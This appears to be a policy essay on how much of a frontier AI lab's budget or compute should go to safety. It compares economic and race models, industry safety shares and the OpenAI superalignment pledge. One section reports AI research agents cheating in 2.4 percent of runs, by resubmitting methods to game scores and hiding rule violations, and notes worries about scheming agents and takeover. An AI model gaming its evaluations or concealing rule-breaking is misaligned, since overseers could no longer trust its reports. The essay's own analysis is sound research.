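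The main argument starts from a value of $10 million for preventing one death, a little below the US regulators' figure of roughly $13 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year. The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so the right amount to spend also depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

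Jones rearranges the marginal rule to give a share:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, so the left side is a mark-up. On the right, δ is the remaining risk, v is the value of people's future lives in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones first tries cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 years for v. Their product is 1.8 percent.

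The full model replaces the guess for η with a curve. Without spending, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction ten years from now. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best share is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives shares from 5.9 percent, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if people also care about one future generation.

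Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

These results don't fit Jones's own estimate of what safety is worth. In the March 2025 draft, removing all the removable risk is worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The cause seems to be mismatched units, since the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but income in ten-year periods. In consistent units, the first dollar would prevent only about 42 cents of expected loss, so with a 1 percent risk the best amount to spend would be zero.

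Making the units consistent has the same effect as dividing the assumed risk by ten. The model then gives spending of 15.8 percent of GDP for a 10 percent risk instead of 1 percent, and 8.3 percent of GDP for a 5 percent risk instead of 0.5 percent. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites had median estimates of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those estimates and Jones's other assumptions could still defend very large spending, but someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent could not.

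*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) arrives at a figure of similar size. It finds that even at Yann LeCun's low estimates of the risk, society should be willing to pay at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid it. The paper compares a world with the risk to one without it, so the figure is the value of removing the risk entirely. It would be a recommended budget only if spending that much made AI safe.

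None of these percentages can serve as a lab's safety share. At Jones's figure for GDP per person, 1 percent of US GDP is about $290 billion, or 30 times Anthropic's total spending in 2025. The money also wouldn't all go to labs. Jones counts the danger that someone uses AI to design a virus, so the spending could include vaccines and disease monitoring. In the Covid comparison, most of the "spending" was economic activity that people gave up, and by the same logic the income lost by delaying AI would count. So a country could spend 1 percent of its GDP on the problem whether its labs spent 5 percent or 50 percent of their budgets on safety.

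### Safety knowledge and hazard at one lab

Gan's model is closer to the decision a negotiator faces. It starts from the lab described earlier, with 50 percent of compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. A regulator then chooses new shares to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator can't take too much service away from customers or delay AI from reaching any level of ability by more than 12 months.

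The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of a lab's programmers and ends when it beats top experts at nearly everything. At the starting shares, this period lasts 18 months. Halving the share for capability research would lengthen it to only about 22 months, because Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute and that the lab's total compute keeps growing.

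Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The rate at which it grows each month is

σ × [½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)]

where s is now safety's share of the lab's compute and σ is 0.086. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, since a lab learns something just by watching the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

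The hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet, is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

The first term in the bracket, h, is the danger of having a model of a given ability around for another month. The second is the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how fast ability is rising. Both h and k increase as models become more able. Slower progress means more months at each level of ability, which adds to the first danger but also gives safety knowledge more time to grow before the next level.

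The hazard is multiplied by e^(−S), which represents the protection from safety knowledge. At the starting share, this factor halves about every eight months. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period. At the starting shares, H is 1.39, which gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Halving the hazard throughout would reduce that chance to 50 percent.

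Gan says these results are the consequences of a scenario, not estimates. Gan took the most important inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and chose most of the others.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff period | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at the starting shares | 75%, with 25% as a lower case | AI Futures Project for 75%; Gan's choice for 25% |
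| Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause | 40% | AI Futures Project's figure for stricter regulation, which Gan treats as a pause |
| Longest permitted delay | 12 months | AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival needs about a year to catch up |
| Starting shares | 50/5/45 | Assumed |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Illustrative, close to Anthropic's recent growth in compute spending |
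| Research speed and quality of service at the end | 10 times the start | Assumed |
| Returns to safety compute | Square root, on half of the learning | Assumed |
| Service that customers may lose | 11.5% | Gan's policy setting |

In the model, safety starts with a larger share of research compute than the 6 percent Anthropic reported. The assumed effect of a pause is a more serious weakness. Gan chose σ so that a year's pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, which assumes that safety research works well. If safety research worked a quarter as well, with everything else the same, the chance of catastrophe at the starting shares would be 98 percent.

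### The share that customers can fund

Gan measures the service customers get by the square root of their compute, adjusted for the quality of the model. If their share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, they keep √(35.2/45), or 88.5 percent, of their service. The 11.5 percent they lose is the most they may lose, and is about two months' worth of service. With capability research still at 50 percent, safety gets the remaining 14.77 percent.

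Holding that share for the whole takeoff period lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. The safety share nearly triples, but learning speeds up by only about 36 percent because of diminishing returns.

The 14.77 percent is the largest constant safety share possible when the regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5 percent of their service. If the limit were 34.5 percent, the safety share could rise to about 31 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 41 percent. With a limit of 69.1 percent, the share could be about 46 percent and the chance of catastrophe would be 31 percent. A safety share of a third of research compute, as in the one-third proposal, would be 25 percent of all compute in this model and would reduce customers' service by about a quarter.

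The regulator can do better by using most of the safety compute early. In the best plan Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share falls in steps until it is back at 5 percent by the middle of the climb in ability. Customers lose no more in total than under a constant share, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent instead of 58. If the chance starts at 25 percent, the same approach cuts it to 14 percent, compared with 16 percent under a constant share.

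Knowledge gained early protects for the rest of the climb, and Gan puts three quarters of the danger in the second half. Customers also lose less at the start, when the lab has less compute and its models are weaker. A simpler plan, with 25.8 percent for safety during the first 30 percent of the climb and 5 percent afterward, does nearly as well and leaves a 52 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator could write that plan into a rule if everyone agreed on how to measure the first 30 percent.

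But early spending works this well only if lessons from weak models still hold for strong ones. In a version of Gan's model where half of the early protection is gone by the end, the constant plan, with 14.5 percent for safety, leaves a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Safety research might also become more productive later, because researchers can study the models they are worried about. But its productivity would have to more than triple over the period before it could make sense to raise the safety share over time relative to the customers' share.

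### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

The extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research, and Gan compares the two by how much danger each removes per unit of service that customers lose. If the compute comes from customers, they get less service while they wait for each new level of ability, which still arrives on schedule. Taking it from capability research leaves customers their share but delays both better models and the end of the takeoff period.

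When safety already has 14.77 percent of compute, moving one more percentage point to it from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than moving it from customers, because safety knowledge then has longer to build up. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as assumed, taking the compute from customers removes more danger.

How much service customers lose from a delay depends on what happens at the end of the takeoff period, when the lab no longer needs compute for capability research. If customers can use all of that compute, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so they lose a lot of service with each month of delay. Taking compute from capability research then removes 0.062 units of hazard per unit of lost service, while taking it from customers removes 0.084, so customers should give up the compute. If customers can't use more than their original 45 percent, they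 lose much less from a delay. The figure for capability research then rises to 0.111, and it should give up compute too.

It is better to take compute from customers if they can use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the takeoff period, and from capability research if they can use less. At 63.5 percent, the two sources are equally good.

The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. Gan finds that when a lab starts with more than 64 percent of its compute in capability research, the compute for extra safety work should come from that research, regardless of what customers can use later. Since paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, Gan concludes that Anthropic should make room for extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the rest, at least 73 percent, includes free users and the company's internal use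 of its models, so the research share could be below 64 percent. For 2025 the figure was at least 62 percent.

How much customers value extra compute matters even more. If that value levels off faster than the square root of compute, the threshold can rise above 100 percent, which means the compute for safety should always come from capability research. Estimates of how buyers respond to the price of AI services support this, but only over short periods. Gan also finds that once customers may lose more than about 30 percent of their service, some of the compute for safety should come from capability research even if customers could use all of the freed compute. On balance, the evidence leans toward taking compute from capability research, but a different way of valuing service could reverse that.

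### A constant share set in advance

A regulator usually has to set safety's share of spending before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Gan represented this uncertainty with 13 versions of the model. In some, safety research is less productive or its lessons carry over poorly to stronger models. In others, the danger continues after the takeoff period, or safety research also makes models more capable. For each budget, Gan looked for the constant split with the smallest worst-case shortfall across the 13 versions, compared with the best constant split a regulator could choose if they knew which version was true.

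In the ten versions without capability spillover, the chosen split came within 0.28 percentage points of the informed choice. That is much less than the 6.7 points the regulator loses by holding the share constant instead of spending early. So uncertainty about how productive safety research will be isn't a good reason to delay setting a share, but the 6.7-point loss is a good reason to let the share change over time.

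Even when the gap is small, the chosen split can leave a high chance of catastrophe. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, that chance is 97 percent, and an informed regulator could do no better with a constant split at the same cost to customers.

Capability spillover makes a bigger difference. If each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would, the chosen split leaves a 58.7 percent chance of catastrophe, barely more than the 58.1 percent without spillover. But an informed regulator could lower that to about 53 percent. With spillover, safety research also brings customers better models sooner, which makes up for some of the service they lose, so the regulator can move more compute from serving them to safety.

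Knowing in advance whether safety research also improves the models removes the largest gap, while knowing whether the research is productive doesn't reduce that gap at all. This is a good argument for paying auditors to find out which safety projects have this spillover.

In this model, spillover is mostly a benefit because it helps customers, and the regulator can spend the gain on safety. People who propose strict definitions of capability research worry instead that labs will use safety projects as cover for moving faster. Gan's model assumes that the regulator can see and enforce every share, so it is of little use for studying a lab that cheats.

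### Labs in a race

The lab in Gan's model also has no goals of its own, and the model represents its rivals only as a 12-month deadline. Race models explicitly include labs' goals and their rivals. They don't give a recommended safety share, but they describe conditions under which labs would choose a low one.

One of the earliest models is in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In it, labs differ in capability, precautions slow them down, and the first to finish wins. If there is a disaster, every lab gets nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, describes the result as a race to the bottom, because each lab that cuts safety to get ahead encourages its competitors to do the same. The race is worse the more the labs mind losing to one another, which Armstrong and colleagues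 call enmity.

For example, suppose two labs know each other's capability. A lab's safety level is the chance that its AI is safe if it wins, and each 0.1 of safety lowers its capability in the race by 0.1. One lab is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The other can overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.3, which gives it nearly a 30 percent chance of winning safely. If losing is worth nothing to it, it will do so.

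The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. In general, the highest level the leader can keep is its lead divided by the enmity, where enmity is 1 if losing safely is worth nothing and 0 if it is as good as winning. With an enmity of 0.25, the leader could keep a level of 0.8. If the labs are tied and there is any enmity, neither can keep a safety level above 0.

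Armstrong and colleagues also found that labs take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. A later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except when the race is very fierce and a lab can almost guarantee a win by skimping on safety. So theory doesn't settle whether a race would be safer if labs published details of their compute.

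*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of labs affects the risk. A fixed pool of resources is split among companies, and each divides its share between speed and safety. When there are more companies, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed, and the chance of catastrophe rises. Once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects the technology to leave it worse off. Dziuda, quoted in UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

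In this model, extra resources always speed up development. They make it more dangerous when there are many companies, but can make it safer when there are few, because each company then has enough for both speed and safety. A limit on compute could therefore increase the danger in an industry with only two or three serious competitors.

For anyone negotiating a safety share, the most useful result is that if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A promise that nobody can check wouldn't have this effect.

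Models differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. Polborn (2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, found that competitors beyond the first two make everyone less reckless. In that model, all the players choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless one determines what that level can be. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can make companies release AI too early, especially if their systems are similar, but that a company may also wait too long so that it can learn from a rival's experiments.

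### Cheaper compute and faster safety progress

Compute keeps getting cheaper, and labs could spend the savings on safety, speed or both. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model the choice with two equations:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

The parameters A and B measure how productive the labs are, α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as models improve. If the labs are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β and less likely when it is smaller.

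Suppose α and β are both one half, and a lab doubles its compute for both safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16 percent, although the lab's safety share hasn't changed. If θ is 0.5, they rise by 19 percent. So a fixed safety share keeps a growing lab as safe as before only if safety doesn't get much harder as models improve. There is little evidence about the size of θ for frontier models, a serious gap for anyone who wants to set a share for several years.

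Jensen and colleagues also find that a very large subsidy to one lab can make a disaster as unlikely as one wants, because that lab no longer has to worry about its rivals. A small subsidy can do harm if it leads the other labs to cut safety to catch up. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen suggests that tying the money to conduct would probably be better, for example by giving a discount to labs that pass a safety audit. That seems sensible but is untested in the model.

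Cheaper compute helps both performance and safety, while cheaper safety work helps only safety. The result about compute therefore doesn't show that cheaper safety work would also just make labs go faster, though people sometimes conclude that it does. In the earlier example of a lab with a possible $1 trillion loss, making safety spending four times as effective cut the best budget from $4.6 billion to $1.8 billion and the remaining expected loss from $2 billion to $0.5 billion. The lab could spend the $2.8 billion it saved on speed, and whether that would cancel out the benefit depends on how much danger the extra speed adds.

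Fudenberg and Koh study faster safety progress more directly in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady pace. A disaster becomes possible once either company's AI gets ahead of that research. The companies can sometimes cooperate by both pausing when they are only a little ahead of the research. But both racing at full speed is also a stable outcome, even if safety research moves almost as fast as the companies can. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan reports that the companies can race forever when the danger is low but not when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make it harder to slow down together.

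### The models side by side

Only Jones and Gan give a percentage. The other rows show what each model recommends or predicts instead.

| Model | Quantity | Main assumptions | Input that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years (5.9–29.5% when one assumption changes) | Extinction risk of 1%, or 10% in consistent units; money can remove half of it | The size of the risk |
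| Gan | 14.77% of a lab's compute if constant; over a third at first, falling to 5%, if it can vary | 75% chance of catastrophe in 18 months; productive safety research; enforceable shares | How much service customers may lose |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader's highest safety level: its lead divided by the enmity | The first to finish wins; a disaster leaves everyone with nothing | The size of the lead |
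| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Fewer companies, and promises that rivals can believe | A fixed pool of resources; speed and safety compete for it | The number of companies |
| Jensen and colleagues | Dearer compute if θ is above α/β, cheaper compute if it is below | Identical labs that buy all their compute at one price | How much harder safety gets as models improve |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | A joint pause when AI is slightly ahead of safety research | Two companies; safety research advances at a fixed pace | The size of the danger |

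## Whether an industry ratio carries over to AI labs

The models of AI risk depend on inputs that somebody had to guess, so it is tempting to skip them and borrow a share from an industry with a longer record. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Hazardous industries spend a known share of their money on safety.
2. That share is roughly right for the danger they pose.
3. AI is at least as dangerous.
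4. Safety money works about as well in AI.

If all four are true, frontier labs should spend at least the same share.

The conclusion follows only if danger and results in premises 3 and 4 are measured relative to the budget. The lab in the earlier example had a budget of $40 billion, an expected loss of $20 billion and a best safety share of 11.5 percent. A power company with a $4 billion budget would have the same best share if its expected loss were $2 billion and each $100 million of safety spending removed 39 percent of the remaining danger. But if the lab's expected loss were also $2 billion, its best safety spending would be zero, because even its first dollar would prevent only a dollar of loss.

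### The share in older industries

The first premise is weak. Nobody has confirmed the nuclear figure of 20 to 30 percent, and the better-documented figures cover only part of what an industry spends on safety. They give the argument only a little support even if, as a defender could reply, it needs only a lower bound. Phase I drug trials take 15 percent of development costs and security takes about a tenth of IT budgets, but these are shares of narrow totals and don't support a minimum of 25 percent for a whole lab.

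The second premise is harder to judge. The Cato Institute concluded that nobody knows whether the added nuclear regulations were worth their cost. Still, the nuclear share came out of decades of accidents, repairs and political argument, and someone would probably have noticed by now if a country were spending ten times too much or too little. This supports a wide range of shares, and only for a mature industry. AI labs today are more like the owners of the first reactors, who had to add safety equipment later, and there is no good estimate of what those owners should have spent.

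Nuclear regulators set a standard for radiation doses, and the plants then spent what it took to comply, so their share wasn't chosen in advance either. A regulator who copied this method for AI would decide how much risk is acceptable and let that determine the share. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) tentatively proposes US regulation that goes partly in this direction. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project wants a monthly ceiling on risk as well as minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research.

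A risk ceiling is hard to apply because nobody can measure a lab's monthly risk nearly as well as a physicist can measure a radiation dose. A regulator can count chips long before it can measure risk, which is a good reason to use a share for now, but not a reason to use the nuclear industry's share.

### Danger for the size of the budget

The case for the third premise rests on forecasts, because the accident record doesn't show that AI is as dangerous as nuclear power. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 cost perhaps $700 billion, and no AI accident has cost nearly as much.

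The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, so one $700 billion disaster in that time comes to $35 million per reactor-year. That is 14 percent of the roughly $250 million a year it costs to run a large US reactor, though the percentage should be lower for modern Western reactors, which are safer than Chernobyl's was. A forecast for a lab with a $40 billion budget would match that 14 percent if it implied an expected loss of $5.6 billion a year, or about a 1 in 180 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster.

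Many prominent forecasts are far worse than that. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years. That is about 1 in 200 a year for the whole industry, but the loss would be far larger than $1 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI from human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz also reports that many people are skeptical. Someone who puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000 a year should reject the premise, since the expected loss would be only 0.25 percent of the lab's budget. But anyone who gives Hinton's estimate even modest weight should accept the premise.

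### What safety money buys

Engineers know many of the ways a reactor can fail and can calculate how thick a containment wall has to be, but researchers don't know how to make sure that an AI much smarter than people would do what they want. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, think that building such a system with anything like current understanding would probably kill everyone. If they are right, the third premise is true and the fourth is false, because a lab could spend a quarter of its budget on current methods and get very little protection.

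The best reply is that some AI failures are well understood. A lab can measure how often a model lies under pressure, change the training and measure again. Spending may reduce those failures about as well as it reduces failures in pipes and valves, but it would be surprising if it worked equally well on problems that nobody knows how to measure.

In the earlier example, as safety work became less effective, the best share of effort for the lab to put into it rose up to a point and then dropped to zero. So even a convincing objection to the fourth premise doesn't show that labs should spend less on safety than nuclear plants do.

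Another difference is that every plant needs its own containment building, while labs can share what they learn from research. For example, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that retrains models to reduce failures such as flattery and political bias, and the agent's code is available for anyone to use. Suppose five labs like the one in the example share all their safety research, so that each $1 billion any of them spends removes 39 percent of the remaining danger at all five. The best total is then $7.8 billion, or about $1.6 billion each, which is a share of 3.9 percent instead of 11.5 percent. The remaining danger at each lab is one-fifth of what it would be if the lab spent the best amount alone.

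The labs wouldn't reach that total voluntarily. If each counted only the danger from its own models, they would spend $4.6 billion between them. Sharing research therefore lowers the proportion each lab should spend on safety but strengthens the case for requiring one. This doesn't apply to monitors and classifiers, which each lab still has to run itself.

Safety spending is also harder to separate from other spending at an AI lab than at a nuclear plant, so even a well-measured safety share for nuclear plants would be hard to turn into a rule for labs.

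### A falling share of a growing budget

A reactor's design changes little over decades of operation, while a lab may release several models a year, each able to do things the last one couldn't. A lab's budget also grows much faster than a power company's. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, it has 16 times as much after two years. If its safety compute grew eightfold in that time, safety's share would still fall from 6 percent to 3 percent.

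Whether that is a problem depends on how fast the danger grows. An eightfold increase could easily be too small if the danger grows with compute and safety problems get harder, but it could be plenty if most of the new compute serves customers. The best argument for a share over a fixed sum is that a share makes safety work grow with the rest of the lab, even when nobody knows how fast the danger is growing.

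But a lab that wanted to go from 6 percent to 25 percent over the same two years would need 67 times as much safety compute as it uses now, and would have to find useful work for all of it.

### Whether labs could use more safety compute

Until recently, the obvious limit on alignment research was the number of researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field had far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Their own work suggests that AI agents could get around this limit. They had agents study how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it, and the agents did better than human researchers.

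*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger test from Anthropic. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and helping with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model, using one chip for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks and rejected methods that made the model less capable.

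The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents closed 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but only 26 percent for flattery, even after more than 200 attempts. More compute for the same kind of search might not help much with flattery.

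Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best methods beat theirs. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favored the agents, because they made dozens or hundreds of attempts and the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a lab can afford to give agents many more tries.

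The whole experiment cost around $12,000, leaving out scoring and monitoring. Running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, so ten failures cost at most $9,600. The agents proposed about 1,660 methods, which would take 830 chip-hours to train, or about $2,500 at an assumed $3 an hour. A lab that spends $250 million a year on compute for safety research, as Anthropic may have done in 2025, could repeat the experiment about 20,000 times.

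So experiments of this size can't sensibly use up a quarter of a frontier lab's compute. The same work on frontier models would take far more compute, since each attempt would mean training a much larger model. Chen and colleagues began this work by having agents help train an early version of Opus 4.8, which came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. A lab could probably use several times as much safety compute this way, though nobody has shown that it could use 67 times as much.

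Chen and colleagues also chose failures that benchmarks can measure. They left out harder problems, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where people may not notice that an agent's solution is wrong. Even with benchmarks, they caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid that they had broken a rule. The rate is low, but it covers only the cheating they detected, and detection should be harder without a benchmark.

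*Can we safely automate alignment research* identifies the same problem of evaluation, and adds that the agents themselves may be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing their own goals. It also argues that agents can do a huge amount of work testing and improving the methods people use to check them, which is a reason for optimism. This work seems the best use for a large increase in safety compute, because better checking would let labs trust more of the agents' other work.

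### 25 percent by 205 points

In November 2026, ptd proposed that labs commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Beyond that, the share would rise as models become more capable. The 25 percent figure is the midpoint of the unconfirmed nuclear range, and the 205-point threshold comes from a comparison of accidents.

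ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from "arguably" the worst AI attack, the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with 169 points. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. Taking $4.5 billion for Binance, Chernobyl was 156 times worse, which is about 7.3 doublings, or 36 points. Adding 36 to 169 gives 205.

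The Chernobyl figure is good enough for this purpose. *The Financial Costs of the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Disaster* (Samet and Seo, 2016) reviews a scattered literature, and GreenFacts explains that Soviet prices and later inflation make any total very uncertain. Belarus alone estimated its losses at $235 billion over 30 years. But because the calculation counts doublings, even using $235 billion for the whole disaster lowers the trigger by only 8 points.

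The Binance figure is much worse. According to Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, thieves took $6.3 billion, other companies froze about $2.5 billion of it, and the net loss was about $3.8 billion. Roberts blames North Korea and found no evidence that AI agents directly carried out the attack, though its speed suggested that the thieves had used AI to improve their methods. A day later, Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that one of Binance's own AI tools was used in the theft. AI was probably involved, but nobody can say how much of the loss it caused, and nothing links the theft to GPT-6 Astra.

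The assumption about doubling matters most. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model can complete about half the time. Epoch AI also warns that other things people care about need not rise in line with the index. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are all self-contained, while most human projects that take months require collaboration. A model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. The danger from models might hardly change for years and then jump when they become able to copy themselves or design a virus.

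The table shows how the trigger moves when one input changes.

| Change | Trigger (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| None | 205 |
| Chernobyl cost $235 billion | 198 |
| Binance lost $3.8 billion | 207 |
| AI caused a tenth of that $3.8 billion loss | 223 |
| Danger doubles every 2.5 points | 187 |
| Danger doubles every 10 points | 242 |

With a threshold of 187 points, the commitment could apply within about a year. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130. The best public score therefore rose 39 points in the 28 months before the Binance theft. At that pace, models would reach 205 around the end of 2028, or earlier if progress keeps speeding up, and 242 in 2031. The commitment also needs to define the score precisely, because Epoch AI may revise the scale and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes a separate version that Anthropic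 calculates with its own unpublished benchmarks.

The trigger would come too late even if every input were right, because it marks the point where an AI attack could do as much damage as Chernobyl, and safety research takes time to produce useful results. For this reason, most of the extra safety compute in Gan's model is used early.

ptd calls the doubling assumption "heavily simplified and inaccurate" and admits that 25 percent is far too little so close to AI that outperforms top experts, which one forecast puts at 210 points. The number's main appeal is that labs might accept it. A 25 percent minimum would still leave up to 75 percent of compute for capability research. By contrast, Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year, and they think even that is probably not enough to prevent an AI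 takeover.

Tying a commitment to what models can do is the part of the proposal worth keeping. It gives labs and regulators time to prepare, and a modest first commitment could make a stricter one easier to agree on later. That is a sensible political argument, but it would support 15 or 35 percent just as well as 25.

### Starting from the danger

Anyone proposing a share can start with two estimates: the expected yearly loss if the lab spent nothing on safety, and the fraction of the remaining danger that each $1 billion of safety spending would remove. Negotiators will disagree about both, so they should keep the full range of estimates. The table applies the earlier formula to a lab with a $40 billion budget, using invented estimates.

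| Remaining danger that $1 billion removes | Expected loss of $5 billion | Expected loss of $20 billion | Expected loss of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | $1.2 billion (2.9%) | $1.8 billion (4.6%) | $2.6 billion (6.6%) |
| 39% | $1.8 billion (4.6%) | $4.6 billion (11.5%) | $7.8 billion (20%) |
| 10% | Nothing | $6.9 billion (17%) | $23 billion (58%) |

A range from zero to 58 percent is too wide to be of much use, but the negotiators can narrow it by deciding how likely each case is. If they think all nine are equally likely, they should choose $6.5 billion, or 16 percent of the budget, because that minimizes the spending plus the average remaining loss. This is more than the average of the nine answers, $5.5 billion, because spending too little in a dangerous case costs more than spending too much in a mild one.

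The expected loss from a catastrophe and the effectiveness of safety spending are both worth arguing about, because each can change the best share substantially. Dropping the $100 billion column lowers the share from 16 percent to 6 percent. If that column stays but $1 billion removes only 10 percent of the danger, the share rises to 36 percent, and if it removes 86 percent, the share falls to 5.5 percent. Experiments like Anthropic's can provide some evidence about what safety spending achieves, at least for failures that a benchmark can measure. Nobody can test the expected loss from a catastrophe in the same way, so that estimate will remain largely a matter of judgment.

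Industry figures are useful as a rough check. A result of 16 percent is close to the figures for phase I drug trials and computer security, so it isn't absurd. A result of 0.1 percent or 90 percent would be a good reason to recheck the inputs. But the industry figures are far too rough to show whether 6 percent or 16 percent is right for a lab.

The calculation also can't show that the lab is safe enough to continue. Even with $6.5 billion of safety spending, the average expected loss is about $7.8 billion a year, almost all of it from the cases where the spending achieves little. Whether anyone should train the model with that much expected loss is a separate decision.

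The estimates will go out of date quickly. A lab should redo them after a serious incident, after new evidence about what safety work achieves, and whenever its models gain a set number of ECI points. With a review every 10 points, the lab would revise its share three times between GPT-6 Astra's 169 points and ptd's 205.

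## Writing a commitment that can be tested

A lab that has decided what share of its effort should go to safety has to promise it in words that someone else can check. OpenAI's 2023 promise of a fifth of its compute was worded so vaguely that even the team expecting the compute didn't know how much the company had promised.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to put "20% of the compute we've secured to date" into this problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team.

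For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work. They all said the team never got anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left, and folded its work into other research, less than a year after the pledge.

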